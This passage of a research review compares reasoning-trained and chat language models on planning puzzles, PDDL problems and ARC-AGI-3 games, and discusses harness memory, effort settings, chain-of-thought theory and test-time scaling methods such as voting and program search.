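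Another of their experiments suggests that the models struggled mostly with carrying out a plan rather than finding one. They put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Occasional errors could cause much of this collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, regardless of the number of disks, will complete the 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts, but the 255 moves for eight disks in only 8%.

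However, a constant rate of slips can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. With 10 disks, it made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but with 12 it made a mistake before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always choose its most likely next token, and it still collapsed. Random token choice is therefore an unlikely cause, though a model can make slips without it.

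None of these objections explains why thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both models in each pair faced the same puzzles under the same limits, and both scored zero on any impossible puzzle. The thinking models also kept their advantage when the models without thinking could use as many tokens on repeated attempts. So the study is fairly good evidence that thinking helps with planning, even though it emphasises where thinking fails.

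### Frontier models against conventional planners

The strongest reasoning-trained models now solve about as many hard planning problems as the best conventional planners. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block stacking, the box-pushing game Sokoban, lift control and deliveries. The largest block problem had 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps.

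The models were given each problem in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. They could not use tools. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem, and any valid plan counted, even if it was not the shortest.

| Solver | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
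| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (chat model) | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, is small and depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the problems about making sandwiches for children, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 of the problems about planetary rovers, compared with 31. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while running R1 takes more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

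When the problems used random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer of them and R1 solved 41% fewer. Gemini's thinking shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have remembered similar problems. But the number it solved fell by seven in those four domains and also by seven in the four it never recognised, so recognition probably doesn't explain its high score.

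GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift problem, so a model can get a very long answer right, although lift problems may be more forgiving than the Tower of Hanoi. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 to its training for reasoning. That training probably explains much of the lead, but the two models differ in other ways, and the study includes no sibling models.

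### Which part of planning does thinking improve?

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with thinking on and off. They used ACPBench-Hard, a test with 1,040 questions of eight kinds, each about one part of planning. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 47.8% to 62.0% on a sample of 800 questions.

To see whether this was a general improvement, they fitted statistical models with one to four separate abilities to the language models' answers. Two abilities gave the best balance between fit and simplicity:

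P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question requires. The function σ turns any number into a probability. 0 becomes 50%, and larger numbers get closer to 100%. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, which covers which actions are possible now, what an action would change, and where a faulty plan first fails. The second, structural enumeration, covers what could ever happen, including whether a fact can ever become true and which conditions every successful plan must meet along the way. In the three-block problem, for instance, every successful plan must at some point have nothing on A.

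One of their examples shows how structural enumeration can fail. In a delivery problem, the model had to find an action that could never become possible, such as unloading an aeroplane at a place with no airport. It chose a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately.

Thinking raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of getting each of these two parts of a question right, and so a 25% chance of getting both right. These changes would raise its chance on the operational part to 86% and lower its chance on the enumeration part to 40%, for an overall chance of about 35%.

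The estimates have no margins of error, so the drop of 0.39 is best read as no clear gain. The examples in the prompt also showed step-by-step reasoning when thinking was on but only answers when it was off, so some of the gain of 1.81 could come from the examples rather than from thinking.

A further experiment tested why the models struggled with structural questions. When asked whether a fact could ever become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.4% without help and 70.0% when given a complete list of the facts that could. It scored only 35.4% when it had to write a program to find the answer, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly. This limits Lawsen's point about programs. A model can write the well-known Tower of Hanoi program, but translating an unfamiliar problem into code is itself difficult.

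The complete list made little difference to the other two kinds of structural question, so a missing list can't be the only obstacle. The models' ability to enumerate structure is also less fixed than the main estimate implies. When Qwen3.5-27B could analyse its failures and try again, its score on questions about what every plan must pass through rose from 53.8% to 65.4%. The largest models in the study have 27 billion parameters, and stronger ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro may not share the weakness.

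### One careful plan or many quick ones

A robot has limited time to plan, so a slow, careful answer may be worth less than several quick ones. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) tested this with simulated robots that had to pack boxes, reach a box behind an obstacle, or collect samples with rovers. A language model proposed actions, positions or both. A conventional program checked the proposals and reported any errors, and the model tried again until it succeeded or 300 seconds had passed. Half of the 16 planners used thinking, and the rest answered directly.

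In 129 of 132 comparisons, the direct planner either beat its thinking counterpart or statistically tied with it. With only 50 trials per planner, even a moderate difference could count as a tie. The direct planners were faster in 32 of 35 speed comparisons. They made more mistakes and used more tokens in total, but the checker caught the mistakes and the planners had time to try again.

Without thinking, a model can make more attempts in the same time, which can give it a better chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose a direct attempt takes 5 seconds and succeeds 10% of the time, while a thinking attempt takes 100 seconds and succeeds 60% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 seconds is 99.8% with 60 direct attempts and 93.6% with three thinking attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may repeat the same mistake, so the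 advantage of quick attempts would be smaller.

This result depends on having a checker that takes almost no resources to use. In induction from fixed examples, a program can serve as that checker by testing each proposed rule against all the examples. In a rule-discovery game, each new test uses up a turn, so thinking before acting should help more there.

The three exceptions, in which thinking did better, all involved Gemini 2.5 Flash packing boxes while choosing the actions and the positions together. Without thinking, models given geometric details often broke simple rules, such as the requirement to move to an object before picking it up. But no version with a language model clearly beat the conventional planning systems, which were also much faster.

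### Recognising a pattern and acting on it

A model may understand a situation and still choose its actions badly. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures. In its reasoning tasks, the model answers questions about a spatial relation, such as which points in a maze connect. In its planning tasks, the model has to create a spatial relation, for example by rotating pipes, one move at a time, until they all connect to a source.

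All 13 models scored lower on planning than on reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 59.5% on reasoning and 49.8% on planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19.2% on reasoning and 4.2% on planning, although it rivalled conventional planners when it had a formal description to work from.

Planning and reasoning scores are hard to compare, though, because a single question is often easier to get right by luck than a whole series of moves. Random choices succeed on 7.9% of the reasoning tasks but only 0.5% of the planning tasks. On the easier half of the benchmark, the two strongest models scored higher on planning than on reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9% on planning and 76.3% on reasoning, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.2% and 34.8%.

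GPT-6 Astra's planning score fell to 17.7% on the harder half. It solved 99% of the easy pipe boards but only 10% of the hard ones, which take at least 40 rotations to solve and allow about 30% more. Since *MindTopo* doesn't compare models with thinking on and off, it can't show whether thinking narrows the gap between recognising a pattern and acting on it. Ge and colleagues also limited answers on the reasoning tasks to 2,048 tokens, which may have lowered some of those scores.

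A sample of planning failures from two of the models was sorted by cause. Of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sampled failures, 41% were poor choices of action and 24% were misreadings of the picture. In a tile puzzle, both models often moved only tiles next to the gap, as in an ordinary sliding puzzle, although any tile could swap with the gap on the easier boards.

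## In long interactive tasks, does the gain come from thinking or from remembering?

In the most direct comparison, on a set of unfamiliar games called ARC-AGI-3, remembering made the bigger difference. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of its history, it did almost as well with reasoning effort set to "none" as at the highest settings. Without that memory, its score depended heavily on effort. This doesn't make thinking unnecessary, because Astra is reasoning-trained at every setting and can also reason in the notes it writes for itself.

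### Games without instructions

On each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. In the game cd82, for example, the player must discover that one key rotates a container, that another applies paint with it, and that the aim is to reproduce a target in the top-left corner. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules from earlier levels, so a player who misunderstands or forgets a rule will probably get stuck.

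*ARC-AGI-3* scores models by comparing their move counts with those of people playing the game for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among those who completed it.

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as a person to complete a level scores 25% on it. ARC Prize stops a model once it has made five times as many moves as the person, so a completed level scores at least 4% and an unfinished one scores zero. The score stops rising once a model needs about 13% fewer moves than the person. Thinking doesn't count as a move, so thinking longer before acting doesn't lower the score.

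Later levels count for more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model could therefore average 0.5% by matching a person on the first level of one game in 13 and completing nothing else.

### From under 1% to 100%

Four leading reasoning-trained models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, so thinking alone was clearly not enough. Scores then rose quickly, but they were not always measured in the same harness. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and carries forward the notes the model writes in its replies. In September, ARC Prize introduced a provider adapter alongside it. The adapter uses the developer's own features to keep the model's hidden thinking from one move to the next and to summarise long histories.

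| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, max effort | 0.5% | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
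| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider adapter |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both of GPT-6 Astra's scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% depended on the adapter. Four other models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have scored above 96% since late September, but ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the harness they used, so it isn't safe to compare their scores with the spring results.

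News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, Astra leads 62.7% to 7.8%. With OpenAI's memory features, it leads 99.9% to roughly 30%. The 30% is an estimate from OpenAI's scorecard, as quoted by a forum user, intenex. Because Astra is far ahead in both cases, much of the progress came from the model rather than the harness.

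Skill at puzzles with fixed examples, such as ARC-AGI-2, doesn't guarantee success in interactive games such as ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### How the early models failed

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff examined 160 attempts by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

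Most often, a model noticed what a move did but didn't work out what the move was for. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. But it never worked out that it should rotate the container to the right side and then paint the target. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. GPT-5.5, for example, took one game for Breakout, an arcade game with a bat and ball.

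In a third kind of failure, a model won a level with a wrong theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves, on the theory that a click teleported its character. The real rule involved matching shapes and pushing, but the first level could be won without working that out. The win was like a "yes" to a positive test that fits both the true rule and a false one. Opus 4.7 kept the same theory in the second level, where it failed and never recovered.

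Better memory would not have fixed that mistake, since the model still had its theory. It might have helped GPT-5.5, which had the opposite problem. In the game ar25, where two objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but didn't settle on that explanation, and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A model that loses its earlier thinking after every move would be likely to do this.

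These replays are useful as illustrations but less reliable as measurements. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used separate runs that prompted it to explain itself. ARC Prize also gives conflicting accounts of how Opus 4.7 played ar25. According to the replay analysis, it understood the mirrored movement by step four. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it took 136 moves to get through the first level by trial and error and never stated the rule, while Opus 4.8 stated it by the fifth grid and finished in 24 moves. The two accounts may describe different runs, or they may differ because it is hard to judge what a model has understood.

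### What the official harness threw away

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty to two features of the standard harness. First, the harness deleted the model's hidden thinking after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

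The instructions to the model may have made this worse. They include the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", which is true of the visible reply but not of the thinking. A model that does most of its work in its thinking and then replies with a move and a short note loses nearly all of that work on the next turn.

The second feature was a 175,000-character limit on the conversation history, beyond which the harness dropped the oldest messages. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 grids, and a move that triggers an animation can produce several. In a level that takes 136 moves, the model would lose access to its first experiments long before the end.

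OpenAI changed both features using settings available to any developer. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation. Compaction replaces an overlong conversation with a summary, so the model can keep what it learned from early moves after the moves themselves are gone. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

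The fall in tokens suggests that much of Sol's thinking in the standard harness went into rebuilding what it had already worked out. Here, memory partly replaces thinking at answer time. But that memory consists largely of earlier thinking, so the experiment can't show that thinking was unimportant.

Sol's score could triple without Sol becoming three times as good at the games, because the scoring squares efficiency. Completing the same levels with 41% fewer moves would produce the same rise. But some of the gain was more substantial. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

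OpenAI gives one score for the two settings together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. That score is also for the public games, whereas official scores come from 55 unpublished games, on which Sol had scored 7.8%. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's scores, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

### The case for each harness

OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way its developer does. It trains its models to think privately, with access to that thinking on later turns, and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A harness that deletes the thinking between turns tests the model under conditions that few users would choose.

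ARC Prize wants a common harness so that it can compare models from different companies on equal terms and keep human knowledge of the games out of the score. Before the release, it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that Duke University researchers had built while looking at a few public games. In a variant of one game, the model scored 97.1% with that harness and 0% without it. In another game, it scored 0% either way, so the harness seems to have supplied a strategy that suited only some games. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

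This second reason doesn't count against retained reasoning or compaction, because neither contains any knowledge of the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted the distinction and would bar harnesses made for the benchmark but allow general settings open to all of a developer's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

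Models may already have been tested on unequal terms. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, some of Claude Opus 5's lead over Sol in July could have come from better memory. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited the lead to stronger logical reasoning, and Opus 5 did solve five games that no model had solved before. Better memory and stronger reasoning could both have contributed.

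Since September, ARC Prize has reported both harnesses. It keeps the standard one because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. People playing these games need that skill less, because they remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. The adapter is therefore probably the fairer test for comparing a model with a person.

### Astra's effort settings with and without memory

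ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the unpublished games at six effort settings in both harnesses. The figures in brackets are the cost of each run.

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
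| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard harness, going from low to max effort raised the score by 45 points. Changing the harness raised it by 36 points at max effort and by more than 80 at low effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and effort set to "none", 34 points higher than at max effort in the standard harness.

Sol's results suggest a reason for this pattern. A model without its earlier thinking must reconstruct the game on every turn, and higher effort lets it do more of that work. A model that still has its earlier thinking can continue from it, which would explain why effort matters so little in that column and so much in the other.

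But the scores may understate how much effort matters with the adapter, because they have almost no room to rise. At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. The scoring gives no credit for most of that efficiency. If Astra used more moves at "none" but still somewhat fewer than the human baseline, its score would barely fall. Costs drop steadily from "none" to max, which hints that this is happening. The small differences in score between the higher settings are probably noise, because ARC Prize publishes single runs, not averages.

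"None" was also the most expensive setting in both harnesses, and in the standard harness it cost almost twice as much as max. One likely reason is that the model rereads its history before each move. TNW gives Astra's prices as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million generated. At those prices, rereading a history of 175,000 tokens costs $1.75 before any discount for repeated text, as much as generating 35,000 new tokens. A model that makes many hasty moves can therefore cost more than one that thinks at length and makes few. The low setting may have cost less than "none" despite scoring worse because a model that fails early also stops early.

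Another possible reason is that Astra reasoned in its visible notes. ARC Prize found that these notes were unusually dense. In the game s5i5, Astra recorded the positions of the controls, the lengths of the moving parts, and an ordered plan for extending one part and retracting others. In another game, it tracked the turn number and the player's position, direction and load. Notes like these are effectively reasoning, and the standard harness carries them forward.

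Visible reasoning could also explain the strangest result in the table, that "none" scored twice as high as "low" in the standard harness. The difference equals almost ten complete games out of 55, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. With no private thinking, Astra may have written more of its reasoning where the harness would keep it. At low effort, it may have thought briefly in private, written shorter notes, and then lost the thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* shows that training can move thinking behaviour into the mode that is supposed to lack it. Counting the visible tokens at each setting would test whether visible reasoning explains the result here.

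The adapter's large effect at "none", a rise from 35.2% to 96.7%, is puzzling for a different reason. If Astra does no private thinking at that setting, the adapter has no reasoning to retain, so the gain would have to come mainly from a better record of moves and notes, with compaction preserving what the standard harness lost. Alternatively, the model may still produce some hidden reasoning at "none", which the adapter keeps. ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's features separately, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

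The 96.7% also doesn't show how a chat model would do with the same memory. The "none" setting limits thinking during the game, but Astra had already gone through reinforcement learning, which may have taught it to explore efficiently and write useful notes even when it answers directly.

When Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens in total. Counting the public games, this comparison covers 167 of 480 possible pairs of runs, probably on the easier games.

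### Memory outside the model

A model can also keep useful memory outside its hidden thinking, for example in programs it writes. In the PRO-LONG harness, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. A rule stored in a program remains available even if it drops out of the conversation, and the program can apply it without the model reasoning through every move again.

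PRO-LONG also keeps the game's history in an external log, from which the model retrieves only the parts it needs. PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses with similar scores, according to research cited in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by Strands Agents, whose own harness is based on this design. In another approach, described in Karten's *Continual Harness*, the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions as it plays.

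Such harnesses can help models that did poorly without them. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. But these results can't be credited to memory alone, because tools that run code can also search through thousands of possible moves and check a plan before the model acts.

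## How much of the gap is extra computation at answer time?

Extra computation at answer time probably accounts for a large part of the gap, but it alone rarely lets a chat model catch up. Writing out intermediate steps lets any language model carry out long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones, and chat models also gain a great deal from it. Giving a chat model hundreds of attempts closes the remaining gap on some tasks but not others. This works best when a program can check each attempt, which is often possible in induction from fixed examples.

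### Why written steps add computing power

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks made of a fixed stack of layers. To produce a token, a transformer passes its input through each layer once. Each layer can do many computations in parallel but can build only on the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can perform per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-32B has 64. Generating more tokens gets around this limit because each new token is added to the model's input, so a result from the top layer becomes input to the bottom layer.

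In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two school exercises, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime to keep each number to a single token. They proved that if a transformer with a fixed number of layers has to answer directly, its size must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If it can write out the intermediate lines, five layers are enough for arithmetic of any length and four for the equations.

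Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it writes:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, a class called TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more than that |
| About n | Any process that reads the input in order and has a fixed number of possible states |
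| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result for transformers that, like real ones, store every number with the same fixed precision. With T written steps, such a transformer can reproduce any logic circuit of about T gates.

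Most of the limits on direct answers depend on unproved conjectures, for instance that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that this question was still open in August 2026. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. All of the theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some choice of weights, but training may never find those weights.

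The limits also apply to problems of growing length, and real prompts may be too short to reach them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that a related theorem, which needs no conjecture, would guarantee that Qwen2.5-7B fails only if the prompt had about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. So the theory gives a good reason why written steps help, but it can't predict how much they help on a prompt of a few hundred tokens.

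Suppose a model has 20 candidate rules and six examples. Testing every rule on every example takes 120 checks. A thinking model can do these one at a time in writing and note which rules have failed. If it drops each rule at the first failure, and a wrong rule fails any given example half the time, it needs only about 43 checks on average. None of these checks depends on another, so a large enough transformer could in principle do them all at once. Steps begin to depend on earlier results when the model uses the example that refuted rule 20 to think of rule 21.

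### Chat models can write steps too

Kurtulush measured how written steps affected three chat models. In one condition, a limit of 32 or 64 tokens forced them to answer mathematics and knowledge questions more or less directly. In the other, they reasoned step by step with up to 2,048 tokens.

| Model | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (contest problems) | MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
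| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% → 91.1% | 16.8% → 84.3% | 74.1% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% → 73.6% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 68.8% → 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.9% → 93.8% | 31.9% → 87.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |

On GSM8K, the smaller Qwen model with written steps scored more than twice as high as the larger one without them. Any comparison that stops the chat model from writing steps will therefore overstate the benefit of reasoning training, because it includes a gain that chat models can get from a prompt. The gains on MMLU were small, perhaps because recalling a fact takes few dependent steps, although the models may also have seen some of those questions in training.

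Part of the gain could come from the instruction to reason rather than from the reasoning. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) tested this in *Post-Reasoning* by telling chat models to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, so that the justification could not affect the answer. On GSM8K, this instruction changed the scores of ten open models by between −1.7 and +2.2 points, compared with the 54 to 68 points that Kurtulush found for written steps. It had a larger effect on the AMC 8 contest, where Llama 3.3 70B rose from 19.8% to 28.7%.

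### What voting can and can't do

Even when a chat model writes out its steps, it usually stops long before a reasoning-trained model would. The simplest way to spend the rest of the budget is to ask the same question many times and take the most common answer, which researchers call majority voting or self-consistency. For nine independent answers to a yes-or-no question, each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

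P = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. If each answer is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers, so it makes a model worse on questions that it usually gets wrong. When there are many possible answers, a model that is right 30% of the time can still win the vote, provided that no single wrong answer is as common.

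Voting also can't replace steps that depend on one another. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a puzzle about two separate paths, each a chain of linked points. The model sees a shuffled list of links and must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given starting point. Suppose each path has length 20 and the model can look up the neighbours of one point at a time. Nineteen lookups are enough to find the answer, but with nine or fewer the model is right exactly half the time. Voting over a thousand attempts of nine lookups each is therefore no more accurate than a single attempt.

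Looking up one point at a time simplifies how a transformer works, but Mirtaheri and colleagues also proved a version for transformers themselves, assuming another standard conjecture. In this version, one sufficiently long chain of thought can solve every such problem, while a vote over very many chains of fixed length does hardly better than chance. In tests on a harder puzzle with branching paths, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning needed many more attempts to make up for a slightly shorter length limit on each one.

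### Chat models with a larger budget

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the chat model Llama 3.3 70B up to 256 attempts at each mathematics or science question and combined the attempts in several ways. It still scored lower than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, its counterpart trained on R1's reasoning. The chat model was competitive only when very little computation was allowed. Wang and colleagues conclude that no amount of computation would close the gap, but this goes further than their data, which stop at 256 attempts.

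In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave chat models five attempts at each question, and a perfect checker counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. The weakest model under this rule came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning-trained model's average on a single attempt on the GPQA science questions, and within 5.5 points on SpatialMap, a test of spatial relations. Large gaps remained on contest mathematics and on two kinds of search problem, satisfying a set of logical conditions and finding the shortest round trip.

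The two near-ties are less impressive than they look, because both tests are multiple choice. Five random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 76% of the time. The problems with large gaps have open-ended answers, so lucky guesses help much less.

A reasoning-trained model can also do well without its usual thinking. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning. They inserted a note saying that it had already finished thinking, so it went straight to writing a solution. With a limit of 700 tokens on the AMC 2023 mathematics contest, it scored 51.3% this way and 28.9% with thinking. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on a single attempt.

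The result at 700 tokens mostly shows that interrupted thinking is nearly useless. Wang and colleagues also found that their reasoning-trained models fell to the level of chat models when thinking was cut short. With no token limit, skipping the thinking phase used a fifth to a half as many tokens, but it lowered accuracy on single attempts in every area except formal theorem proving. With voting at equal token limits, neither mode was clearly better. On AIME 2024, skipping thinking scored 46.7% and thinking scored 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

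Ma and colleagues' study is also poor evidence about chat models, because the model that skipped its thinking was still reasoning-trained. Qwen's chat model with the same architecture did much worse on AIME, programming and theorem proving, even with many attempts.

### One long effort or many short ones

Small chat models benefit more from spending extra tokens on separate attempts than on extending or revising a single one. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that Falcon3-7B scored 81.5% on GSM8K with one long chain and 91.4% when several copies wrote shorter chains and debated the answer, using the same number of tokens. Plain voting gave the same advantage, so the debate added nothing. The single chain was allowed 8,192 tokens, but its accuracy stopped improving at about 274. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that no method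 beat repeated sampling with the same amount of computation. Methods in which the model criticised or rewrote its own answer did worse than sampling in all 12 comparisons.

Larger models gave the opposite result. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared separate attempts with attempts that each built on the last, using five open models, three of them chat models. Building on earlier attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest difference was on AIME 2025, where the chat model Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six linked attempts and 30.0% with six separate ones.

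Much of that difference may come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, which is short for a hard contest problem. A linked attempt could continue unfinished work, whereas a separate attempt had to start again. On GPQA, the chat model Kimi K2 gained only about one point from linking. Results for some of the linked runs also differ by ten points or more between the paper's tables, though not for the Qwen3-235B result.

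Among reasoning-trained models, a longer single effort usually beats many short ones. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a score of about 0.49 for successive refinement and 0.45 for separate attempts when both used 160,000 tokens. Combining the two methods worked best. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-OSS-20B look for mistakes in mathematical proofs, and up to 16 low-effort attempts could not match one at high effort. As an exception, Wang and colleagues found that voting beat repeated revision for models trained on R1's reasoning. But an outside procedure prompted those revisions, whereas the models had learned to revise within their own thinking.

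Dividing the gap into one share for computation and another for training is therefore misleading. Small chat models soon stop improving as their answers get longer, and reasoning training seems to be largely what lets a model benefit from thousands of extra tokens.

### Searching for rules with a chat model

When the examples are fixed, a chat model can write each candidate rule as a short program. A computer can then run the program on every example and discard it if any output is wrong, so the model needs to produce the right rule only once. If each program has a 0.1% chance of being right, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 2,048 independent programs is right. Majority voting would almost never select an answer that rare.

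Ryan Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, used this method on the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles. Given prompts that showed careful step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o wrote around 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and revised some of them after seeing their output. Greenblatt chose among the programs by how well they reproduced the puzzle's examples. The method solved 50% of the public test puzzles, whereas GPT-4o alone had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. A version with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43%, according to ARC Prize, still above the 35% that o1 later reached at high effort.

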